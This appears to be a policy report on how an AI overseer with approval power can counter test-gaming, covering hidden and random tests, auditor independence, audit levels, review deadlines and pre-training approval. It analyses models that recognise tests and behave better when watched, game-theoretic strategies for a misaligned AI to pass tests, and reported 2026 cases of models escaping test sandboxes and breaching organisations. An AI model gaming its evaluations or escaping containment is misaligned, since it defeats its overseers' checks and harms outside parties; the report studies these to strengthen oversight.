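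Differences between developers make this worse. If one developer can tune its model to the test at half the usual cost, it can afford to add almost 40 points to the model's score, so a model with a true score of 45 passes even when the pass mark is 80. To stop that developer's unacceptable models, the overseer would have to raise the pass mark to 100, and would then reject every other developer's models with true scores of 80 or less.

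All of this assumes that the overseer knows what tuning costs. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule for simple cost structures like the one in the example, but showed that the general problem is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the intractability result to finding a rule that is only better than its close neighbours. An approximate correction can still be worth making. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, using deliberately inaccurate estimates of how hard it would be for spammers to change their messages. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

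### Giving a tunable score less weight

An overseer can also keep the test but rely on it less. Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that the overseer should give a score that developers can manipulate less weight than its track record justifies.

In their model, a decision-maker sees a score and multiplies it by a weight β to estimate the applicant's true quality. Applicants inflate their scores in proportion to that weight, and some are better at it than others. In the simplest case, where quality and skill at gaming vary equally and independently, the average squared error is

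(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from giving real differences too little weight, and the second is the error from rewarding skill at gaming. Before anyone games the score, it matches true quality exactly, so a naive decision-maker sets β at 1. Once developers game it, the error is 1, the same as from ignoring the score.

A decision-maker that notices the problem can re-estimate how well scores predict quality. If it starts with a weight of 1, the new data support a weight of only 0.5. Applicants then game less, and the next round of data supports 0.8. The weight eventually settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32, but the best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Going slightly below 0.68 barely reduces accuracy at first, because 0.68 is the best weight for the existing data, but it immediately reduces gaming, which improves the data.

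It is hard for the overseer to stick to a weight of 0.59. Once applicants have responded to it, the data support a weight of 0.74, and a rejected developer could prove that its score should have counted for more. If the overseer gives in, later developers will expect the same and tune more to the test. So the overseer has to commit in advance to giving scores less weight than the data support, perhaps through a published rule that its own staff can't waive.

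The best weight to put on a test result also falls as the stakes rise, at least when the better applicants are no worse at gaming than the others. The same result should therefore count for less when approval is worth $10 billion than when it is worth $10 million. Frankel and Kartik assume that gaming is worthless in itself and that the decision is a matter of degree. An overseer with a veto makes a yes-or-no decision, so the closest equivalent to the weight is how much a test result raises the probability it assigns to the model being acceptable. If all developers were equally skilled at tuning and differed only in the quality of their models, the overseer could work out how much each had tuned and subtract the effect, so it would not need to reduce the weight.

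### A test designed with falsification in mind

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study a yes-or-no decision in which the applicant can secretly falsify the test's inputs. They ask which test is best for the decision-maker if the test can use any rule, including one that approves with a probability between 0 and 1.

When falsification is expensive, a higher pass mark is enough, such as 80 in the table above. But suppose tuning costs only $4 million a point and the scale ends at 100. Developers can then afford to add almost 50 points, so even a pass mark of 100 lets through every model with a true score above 50. The test that Perez-Richet and Skreta recommend guarantees approval only at a measured score of 100. The chance of approval falls by two percentage points for each point below 100, so a model that scores 55 has a 10% chance and one that scores 50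 has none.

The developer of a model with a true score of 55 could spend $180 million to reach 100 and win an approval worth $200 million, for a gain of $20 million. Without tuning, a 10% chance of approval is also worth $20 million, so the developer has no reason to tune. Developers of acceptable models tune to 100 and are certain to be approved, and the overseer can strengthen their reason to tune by slightly lowering the odds of approval for measured scores between 60 and 99. If true scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100, one approval in 41 is false under this rule, compared with one in five under a plain pass mark of 100.

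That is a large improvement, but it still falls short of the 98% bar, which allows one in 51. It also means approving some models by lottery after they have proved unacceptable. No overseer could defend that if one of them might cause a catastrophe, so the lottery is more useful for measuring how much the overseer loses when tuning is easy than as a design to copy.

This commitment is easier to keep than the one Frankel and Kartik need, because only the test has to be fixed in advance. If a testing body runs the lottery and reports only "approve" or "reject", the approving body will follow the report willingly, since most of the models recommended for approval are acceptable. But the approving body must not see the scores, or it will refuse the lottery's unacceptable winners, which would restore the incentive to tune.

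Perez-Richet and Skreta show that if tuning costs nothing, no test of this kind gives the overseer any information. A way to detect tuning then helps, because the overseer can discount a result according to how much tuning went into it. Detection is most valuable where tuning is cheap.

### Products that recognise the test

Car emissions testing is the best-known case of manufacturers learning to beat a regulator's published test. In the United States, as Perez-Richet and Skreta describe, manufacturers do most of the testing at their own facilities, and the Environmental Protection Agency audits the data and runs some tests itself. Some vehicles, most famously Volkswagen's diesel cars, contained "defeat devices", software that kept emissions within the limits during a test and controlled them less effectively the rest of the time.

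The software responded to the conditions of the test, so a stricter limit or a second run in the same laboratory would not have exposed it. The regulator had to measure emissions in conditions that the software would not recognise as a test, such as ordinary driving. Similarly, an AI overseer needs evidence from real use or from tests that closely resemble it.

Kovařík and colleagues collect similar cases. Some smartphones run faster when they detect a common benchmark. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began rejecting them months later, when a firmware update with a deliberate delay took effect. Developers can also get this result without planning it. In one experiment, researchers tried to keep digital organisms from replicating quickly by checking their replication rate at particular moments. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly at those moments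 and quickly the rest of the time. An AI developer that repeatedly keeps whichever version passes is selecting in a similar way, so an overseer that looks only for deliberate cheating will miss some tuning to the test.

### Hidden, random and combined tests

A developer cannot tune a model to the particular questions in a held-out test, because the developer has not seen its content and cannot train on it. Such a test gives less protection against tuning to a style of question, and its protection weakens as results and questions leak. Kovařík and colleagues add that models train on much of the internet, so a model may recognise a test from what people have written about it. People write more about a test as it becomes more useful.

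A hidden test also has to measure the right thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which six AI companies compete on 13 benchmarks, and compared each benchmark score with how well the models served the users it was most relevant to. In the runs where language models played the companies, replacing public benchmarks with hidden ones narrowed the gap between score and usefulness on ten benchmarks and widened it on three. One of the three tested clinical reasoning. Its hidden version gave less credit for medical knowledge and more for general reasoning, which the companies had developed further, so scores rose although the models were no more useful to doctors.

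When the hidden questions required the same mix of skills as the public ones, the effect had no consistent direction. The researchers built the difference in skills into the simulation, so the result can't show how often real hidden tests differ from public ones in this way. They present the result as a hypothesis and say it is unclear whether it applies to FDA-style approval. An overseer can guard against the problem by running untuned models on both the public and hidden versions and checking that the results agree.

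Choosing tests at random protects them even if developers know the pool they come from. Suppose the pool contains 50 tests, the overseer draws five, and an unacceptable model passes only the tests its developer has tuned it to. If the developer has tuned it to ten tests, the model has about a one in 8,400 chance of passing all five. If the developer has tuned it to 40, the chance is 31%. So the pool has to be large enough that tuning the model to most of it takes more work than making the model safer. Adding new tests also helps, since the developer has to tune the model to those too.

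Combining tests with unrelated weaknesses can make tuning to them more expensive, depending on how the overseer combines the results. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's basic model, the lender adds everything into one total, so an applicant who fakes needs to fake only the cheapest item. If the overseer requires a pass on every test, the developer has to beat them all. Suppose beating three tests separately would cost 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The total is 0.7, more than the 0.6 for real improvement in the loan example. But if one change to the AI model beats all three, the total may be no more than 0.3. An overseer can check for this by tuning an AI model to one test and seeing whether its scores on the others rise without any real gain in safety.

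Training records could show whether the developer has trained the model on material that closely resembles the test, how many versions it compared and which results it used to choose between them. The overseer could discount the score accordingly, as Perez-Richet and Skreta's result on detection suggests. Similar material doesn't prove intent, because the developer may not realise that its data resembles a test the overseer has kept secret. But the overseer only needs to know how far to trust the score, which is easier to establish than intent. A developer could also withhold or alter records, so they are most useful if it has to preserve them from the start of training, before it knows which parts will look bad.

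### Tests that a model cannot tell from real use

All these designs assume that only the developer adapts. A model that recognises tests, as recent ones increasingly do, could adapt by itself. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, ask what an overseer could learn if the model could not tell a test from real use and did not remember earlier tests. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. The assumption is more natural for software than for people, since an overseer can run many copies of a model or reset it after each test.

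In their model, each task offers a good action and a bad one. An aligned AI always takes the good one. A misaligned AI gains R from taking the bad action in real use, loses 1 from taking the good one there, and gets 0 if the overseer doesn't deploy it. The overseer runs N tests and deploys the AI only if it behaves well in all of them. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Because every situation looks the same to it, the misaligned AI has to use one probability g of behaving well, in tests and in real use alike.
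2. If it always behaves badly, the overseer never deploys it and it gets 0.
3. If it always behaves well, the overseer deploys it, but it goes on behaving well and loses 1.
4. It therefore does best by mixing. It passes every test with probability gᴺ, so its average payoff is gᴺ[R − (R + 1)g], which is highest when g = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).
5. However many tests there are, g stays below R/(R + 1). Each extra test is another chance to catch it, so the probability that it passes them all falls towards zero.

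If R is 9, a misaligned AI has a 13% chance of passing ten tests and a 0.2% chance of passing 50. Testing also restrains a misaligned AI that passes, so after ten tests it would behave well in real use 82% of the time.

These figures are much better than the 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests in Kovařík and colleagues' coding example, in which the assistant also couldn't tell tests from use. The difference comes from what the AI loses by behaving well in real use. The coding assistant loses nothing, so it can misbehave very rarely. If the company adds more tests, the assistant misbehaves even less often, and its chance of passing stays near 37%. Chen and colleagues show that an overseer can get an AI to behave well every time if the AI would rather behave well in use than not be deployed. An overseer doesn't know which of these cases it faces, so it shouldn't assume that more tests will always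 expose a misaligned model.

In this model, tests can expose a misaligned AI even if the overseer commits to nothing in advance, because the overseer already wants to deploy after enough clean tests and to refuse after a bad action. Commitment becomes essential if the AI remembers its tests and the overseer hides only how many there will be. If the overseer draws the number at random and sticks to it, a misaligned AI does best to misbehave at the first opportunity, which is nearly always a test. But the draw sometimes calls for deployment before any test, and an overseer that is free to back out would do so whenever it has serious doubts about the AI. Chen and colleagues find that without commitment a misaligned AI anticipates this, and the tests become worthless.

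Hiding the difference between tests and real use can work even when done imperfectly, provided there are enough tests and every clue the AI might see in real use also appears in some of them. Chen and colleagues list three conditions for a suitable task: the overseer can simulate it convincingly, the action has consequences only in real use, and the overseer can tell good actions from bad ones. Writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check meets these conditions well, but long-term planning tasks do not. Some of the gravest risks, such as a model with real control over a company's computers, are especially hard to simulate convincingly.

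### What to keep secret

Secrecy protects a test only for a while. Hardt and colleagues point out that information leaks, that outsiders can often work out a hidden rule from the decisions it produces, and that the law sometimes requires openness. Publishing the test also has benefits. A standard can't deter developers who don't know it, and companies can't plan a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars around an unknown requirement. Outsiders need to see the test to judge whether it measures the right thing and whether the overseer treats companies equally. A developer accused of tuning needs to see some of the evidence to answer the charge.

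An overseer can meet most of these needs by publishing its rule and keeping secret only the current test questions and who will be randomly checked. The published rule could state which dangers the overseer tests for, how strong the evidence must be, how it combines results and how often it makes random checks. Applicants to Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's lender similarly know how likely a check is but not whether they will face one. The overseer could publish old questions once it stops using them, and let independent reviewers see the current ones in confidence. The unpublished US framework keeps even the rule secret, which gives up deterrence and outside scrutiny for little extra protection against tuning to the test.

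Test questions about some dangers could themselves help someone build a weapon. For those questions, confidential review may have to replace publication permanently, and the public then has to rely on the reviewers' independence.

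## The overseer's independence, expertise and deadlines

Secret tests and random checks protect the public only if the people who run them investigate thoroughly and report what they find. An evaluator may hold back because it needs the developer's permission for access to the model, or because it wants the next contract. A public agency may lack the staff to investigate thoroughly, and it may worry more about mistakes that people will notice than about other mistakes.

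### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The clearest evidence on auditors paid by the firms they audit comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm, which the plant chooses and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) checked these audits by having a technical agency repeat a sample of the readings unannounced. In 29% of audits, the auditor had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably to avoid attention. Some auditors had apparently taken no readings, since plants could buy a report for as little as $200, less than the readings would have cost.

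As safeguards, the state already recertified audit teams every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports, but the plant still picked and paid its auditor.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the terms for half of 473 plants, chosen at random:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor that the experiment assigned to it at random.
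2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. The technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings it would repeat.
4. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how accurate the repeat readings showed it to be.

Auditors on the new terms were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the average gap between their readings and the repeat readings was 50% to 70% smaller. The result was the same within audit firms that worked for both groups of plants at the same time, so the same firms reported more honestly when the plant no longer hired them. Average emissions from plants on the new terms also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if the regulator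 learned how much they polluted.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. An overseer that set up a central fund but skipped the repeat checks couldn't count on the same result.

Even modest dishonesty by an evaluator would matter to an AI overseer. If the evaluator in the worked example reported a quarter of failures as passes, the number of unacceptable models that pass would double from four to eight, and the chance that a passing model is acceptable would fall from 95% to 91%.

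The Gujarat reforms would help less if the evaluator were honest but mistaken. Auditors there could measure a plant's emissions directly, and a second team could measure them again soon afterwards. In AI testing, a repeat check would expose an evaluator that left out bad results or barely tried to elicit the model's abilities, but it would not reveal a danger that both evaluators' methods miss. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified evaluators. The plants cut their emissions because the regulator could fine or close them, so more truthful reports about AI models might change little if nobody had the power to act on them.

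### Who checks AI developers now

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes outside evaluation as it stood in December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access any customer has. Developers took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts, and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

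Brundage and colleagues propose audits at four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They stress that their cost figures are very rough guesses.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
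| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, safety documents and staff | Problems in whatever they did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, safety decisions as they happen, and relevant internal messages | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
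| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records across the company's computers, and its sites at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year and the two higher levels no earlier than 2027, if heavy investment began soon. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk was among the first audits at AAL-1.

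AAL-1 is a weak basis for approval because the auditors largely take the company's statements at face value, and a developer seeking approval has strong reasons to shape those statements. Cost is a poor reason not to audit more thoroughly, since a $1 million audit costs 0.1% of the value of a $1 billion approval. The larger obstacles are a shortage of standard methods and of secure ways to show auditors a company's secrets.

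Even an accurate audit can mislead if it covers too little. Companies run many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. Auditors may correctly find that the public model is well controlled but miss a more dangerous one used by staff. The company may also change the audited version's filters or tools a week later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. An overseer that considers one proposal at a time could easily overlook these things.

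The rules on independence also tighten with each level. AAL-2 requires auditors to have several sources of income, disclose their terms of engagement and observe waiting periods when they move between auditing and industry. The developer can still pay the auditor until AAL-3, which requires someone else to pay. The Gujarat results suggest changing who pays at a lower level, because the older safeguards there failed while plants still paid their auditors. A common fund financed by developers could pay for audits at any level, and repeating a fifth of them in full would raise the total cost by only about 20%. Brundage and colleagues do call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more auditing. That is a reason to have someone else set the standards, though it doesn't make the proposal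 wrong.

Central payment wouldn't solve the problem of access. A private evaluator that complains publicly may not get to see the developer's next model. An overseer with a veto can treat a refusal of access as a reason to reject the proposal. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see decisions and training runs as they happen, which they can't do by testing a finished model. But the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) noted in November that the two companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense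 with their evaluations. Embedding also brings evaluators closer to the people they judge. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their experiment shows that incentives can still improve auditors' reports, but it also took away the audited plants' power to choose and dismiss their auditors.

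Government evaluators don't need a developer's fees, but they do need money and independence from politicians. The US testing centre, a small division of the Commerce Department now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That whole budget would pay for at most ten audits at AAL-2. The Associated Press reports that the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now also serves as acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

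Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and as long as the centre doesn't publish its findings, outsiders have little way to tell whether anyone has changed them. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor the voluntary safety accord that leading AI companies signed in September.

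More money wouldn't immediately supply the missing expertise. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely they act. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists. They would have private auditors do most of the work under a public body that sets standards and can revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would ease the staff shortage, but the public body would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit.

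### Deadlines and the mistakes that people notice

An overseer's mistake is obvious when a model it approved causes a disaster, but hardly anyone can point to the loss when it blocks a model that would have done good. An overseer that wants to avoid blame would therefore tend to set its approval standard too high. If the loss from a harmful model (L) is nine times the benefit of a safe one (B), the overseer should require a 90% probability that the model is safe. An overseer that takes full blame for harm but feels only a third of the lost benefit would act as if L were 27 times B, and would require 96%.

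Delay is easy to see, and companies complain about it at once. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA objected less to the drugs it rejected than to how slowly it approved the others. In 1992 Congress passed a law under which drug companies pay fees towards the agency's reviews and the agency works to deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that everyone can see a missed deadline and the resulting budget cut is certain and quick, while the damage from a poor approval is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear.

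In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, reported with Zucker and Avorn that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA found errors in their data. Carpenter published corrected figures but said the agency's own records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* compares the two versions.

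| Drugs with a severe warning or a safety withdrawal | Approved near the deadline | Other approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected figures, 1993 to 2005 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrected difference is large but depends on few drugs, about 13 in one group and 11 in the other. Disputes about individual drugs therefore matter a great deal, because if four of the 13 turned out not to belong in their group, a simple comparison would no longer be statistically significant at the usual level.

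In their 2012 study, which covered a longer period, Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals pile up just before deadlines, and that these late approvals more often led to withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that these problems may have arisen because the agency cut short its work on labels and on warning doctors about risks as the deadline approached. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reanalysed the question with corrected data and additional control variables, and found the link between late approvals and safety problems neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist when he criticised the 2008 study, so his employer had a stake in the answer, as Carpenter did in his own result.

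Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they reach the deadline more often and would cause more trouble afterwards even if the deadline did no harm. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing similar drugs, but they couldn't rule it out without random assignment. The evidence is a reason to watch for rushed approvals, but it doesn't establish how much harm deadlines cause. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a good drug sooner, and the researchers accept that deadlines may do more good than harm overall.

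Whether or not the drug result applies to AI, deadlines can do damage by leaving too little time for testing. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so it can't be finished within the 30-day US review window, and even an AAL-1 audit may not be. In the worked example, passing one test isn't enough for approval, so an overseer without time for a second test should reject the model. An agency under pressure to look prompt and helpful may approve it instead.

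If the developer may go ahead once the overseer's deadline passes, it gains by answering questions slowly, and an understaffed overseer will approve models by default. If the model stays blocked until the overseer decides, the developer has a reason to cooperate, but the overseer can veto a proposal by doing nothing. Rules could avoid both problems by pausing the deadline while the overseer waits for the developer and requiring the overseer to publish reasons for its own delays.

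### Sharing authority through contracts and error budgets

If the regulator can't evaluate everything itself, it could leave some decisions to the companies and keep the ones the companies would abuse. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes doing this with delegation contracts. A company would seek approval for a specific deployment, meaning a model with its prompts, tools, limits and a fallback such as human workers. It would claim that, until a stated expiry date, this system fails less often than a set limit across a declared mix of uses. The regulator would set an error budget, which is the total risk of false approval it will tolerate from the company, and the company would divide this budget among its products. An independent adjudicator would choose and grade the audit sample.

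The company has an incentive to overstate the share of routine tasks. Suppose its system fails in 2% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and users bring equal numbers of each. The true failure rate is 6%, above a limit of 5%. If the company declares that 80% of tasks are routine, an auditor who samples in those proportions will find a failure rate of 3.6% on average, which is below the limit.

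The proposed remedy is a charge based on the tasks that users actually bring, which cloud platforms and app stores could observe. If q is the true mix and d the declared one, the average charge is

λ(‖d − q‖² + 1 − ‖q‖²),

where λ (lambda) sets the size of the charge and ‖d − q‖² is the sum of the squared differences between declared and true shares. The charge is lowest for an honest declaration. It doesn't produce complete honesty, because a tiny misstatement raises the chance of approval by more than it raises the charge. But it limits how much failure the company can hide to at most

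½ (p_max − p_min) √(CV/λ),

where p_max and p_min are the highest and lowest failure rates among the C kinds of task, and V is what approval is worth to the company. In the example, if λ is ten times V, the company can hide at most 1.8 percentage points. Halving that would take a charge four times as large.

The formula has a flaw that deVadoss does not discuss. An honest company in the example would pay λ/2 on average, or five times what approval is worth, so it wouldn't apply. The overseer could fix this by subtracting the part of the charge that depends only on the tasks users actually brought. The company would then pay only for the squared difference between the declared and observed shares, and would have the same incentive to declare honestly.

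deVadoss would test a system on real requests to stop it from behaving better when it recognises an audit. Before the system starts work, the auditor secretly picks a random sample of the coming requests and publishes a cryptographic commitment, which conceals the choice but prevents the auditor from changing it. The adjudicator grades the sampled results afterwards. In the calculations, a system passes if it fails at most 11 of 400 requests. A system that normally fails 6% of requests, but cuts its failures by 60% when it recognises a test, would pass an ordinary audit 74% of the time if it recognised every test. With the secret sample, it would pass 0.2% of the time.

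A sealed audit needs a system that is already in use, so it can't support the first decision to release a model that might cause a catastrophe. Its sample is also far too small to rule out rare disasters, and if the sample were large enough, somebody would have to grade every result in it.

The error budget matters when a company keeps submitting new versions. The regulator can halve the permitted chance of a false approval each time, as with repeated tests. An alternative, alpha-investing, restores some of the company's budget whenever a version passes. deVadoss simulated 24 applications in a row, in which the unacceptable versions had a failure rate exactly at the limit.

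| Rule for each new application | Acceptable versions approved | Chance of at least one false approval in 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the permitted error | 21% | 1% |
| Repeat the same test | 94% | 23% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% |

Alpha-investing limits the expected proportion of approvals that are false, and deVadoss argues that this may be what a regulator cares about. Repeating the same test offers no such guarantee, but it did slightly better in this simulation on both measures in the table. Neither method is good enough if a single false approval could be catastrophic, and the halving rule soon blocks nearly everything.

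An average failure rate can also hide a small group of uses where failures are dangerous. If a system fails on 15% of requests in a group that makes up 1% of the total, and on 2% of all other requests, it still has an 85% chance of passing an audit of 400 requests under the 5% limit. Checking that group reliably would require a total sample of about 31,200 requests. For an AI overseer, the group might be requests about dangerous biology, and the overseer would do better to test those separately.

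deVadoss also shows how counting only incidents encourages excessive caution. Suppose a system starts to fail 20% of the time and the fallback fails 1% of the time. Switching to the fallback always reduces the number of incidents, but it makes things worse overall if its extra cost per task exceeds 19% of the harm from one failure. An overseer judged on incidents alone would switch anyway.

All the numerical results come from calculations and simulations with invented failure rates, and no language model or working product was tested. deVadoss designed the simulations after drafting the mathematical claims and says the simulations do not test those claims independently. A planned next step is to try the sealed audit on a real software agent whose results a computer can check.

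Two attacks remain unanswered. In one, the company controls the grading, so even a random, secret sample yields false results. deVadoss says only that the adjudicator must be independent. The Gujarat arrangement offers a starting point, in which graders are assigned and paid centrally, and a random share of their work is graded again. The platforms that observe users' tasks would need similar checks, since a cloud company that earns money from a model also benefits from its approval.

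In the other attack, the system changes the tasks that users bring. A coding assistant that does well on routine work may attract harder work, making an honest declaration false within months. A company could also encourage this shift after its audit. The regulator would see the same change in the logs either way, and the charge would penalize the honest company as much as the one that encouraged the shift. Shorter approvals would limit how far the mix of tasks could drift, but the company would have to apply more often, which would use up its error budget faster.

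## Approving a training run before the model exists

A veto over release comes too late if a model causes harm during development or if someone steals it before then. Some proposals therefore require permission before training starts. The overseer then has no model to test, so it has to judge the developer's plan: what the developer wants to build, what capabilities it expects the model to have, and how it will contain the model while it measures them.

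"Training" covers two activities with different dangers. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in a large collection, and it takes no actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a web browser, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A model in RL can act on other people's computers during training if its sandbox fails to contain it.

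### Harm before release

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) criticised rules under which a developer builds a system, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. That order works for cars because a faulty brake line doesn't threaten the public until the car is on the road. Korzekwa thinks it fails for advanced AI, partly because nobody can reliably test a finished model and partly because the model may do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. Influence outside its test environment would be useful to a system that plans towards goals, and the system might get out through a software flaw or by deceiving an employee. Escaping may not take much ability. The Morris worm of 1988 made no high-level decisions, yet it reached an estimated 6,000 of the internet's 60,000 computers within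 a day.

In 2023 Korzekwa's examples of AI finding such openings included a program that exploited a glitch in a video game. The 2026 examples involved real organisations:

- Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with other organisations.
- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.
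- On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in a training run exploited a flaw in the settings of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next, describes about a dozen incidents at OpenAI, some involving US government websites, in which models did things nobody had instructed them to do. It says that Google and Meta have disclosed escapes too. OpenAI now accepts Korzekwa's premise. It said in an August statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

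These incidents are strong evidence for overseeing training and testing, but weaker evidence for requiring permission beforehand. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks in August to harden its research environments and attack them itself, but still missed the DNS flaw that a model found in September. An outside reviewer could easily have approved the same setup. The reviewer's advantage would have been independence from the release schedule. Months before the July attack, two employees told executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time.

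The risk of theft, which Carpenter and Ezell raised, is a clearer reason to decide early. When *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* was written, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. An overseer that decides before training can insist on better security first. Anthropic has imposed a similar condition on itself. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, partly to protect the weights better, and will wait longer if the improvements fall short.

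A developer can also use a model internally for months without releasing it, including to build the next one. A veto that covers only public release would not prevent this. Amodei's second essay on pacing AI, published on 30 November, proposes a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to help improve its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version.

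### How sure the overseer should be

The approval rule from the first section needs one change here, because the overseer can still refuse release after it has allowed training. Suppose it will decide on release with the two independent tests from the worked example, which together pass 90.25% of acceptable models and 4% of unacceptable ones. Let M be the harm that an unacceptable model does before that decision. Leaving aside the cost of training, the overseer should allow the run when

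p > (M + 0.04L) / (M + 0.04L + 0.9025B).

With L at fifty times B, the bar is 69% if an unacceptable model does no harm before release, 89% if M is five times B, and just over 98% if M is as large as L. A good test at release therefore justifies a more lenient decision about training, provided that the harm comes only after release. Korzekwa argues that it may come before.

The overseer also has little information to distinguish one plan from another. If 19 of every 20 proposed runs are harmless and the overseer can't identify the twentieth, each run has a 95% chance of being acceptable. The overseer should then allow every run if it requires at least an 89% chance for approval, and block every run, including the 19 harmless ones, if it requires 98%.

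### The case against deciding early

Opponents of early approval start from this lack of knowledge. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that the main risks are speculative and poorly understood, so premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress. He also doesn't want to wait for research that could take decades to mature. He wants companies to adopt rough commitments now and revise them often, much as they develop their products. A legal requirement to prove a run safe in advance conflicts with that approach because it would set a standard of proof before anyone knows what good proof would be.

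Companies have also resisted the veto itself. In its June 2026 policy blueprint, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI supported mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models but said the evaluators' job should be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". In the same post, the policy writer Dean Ball worries that classified testing could become a licensing system in practice.

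Delaying a training run is expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security standards OpenAI adopted after July caused significant costs and delays to its research, and that its new monitoring increases the computing needed for the work it covers by an estimated 20%. A veto in one country also holds back only the developers there. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei as opposing a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

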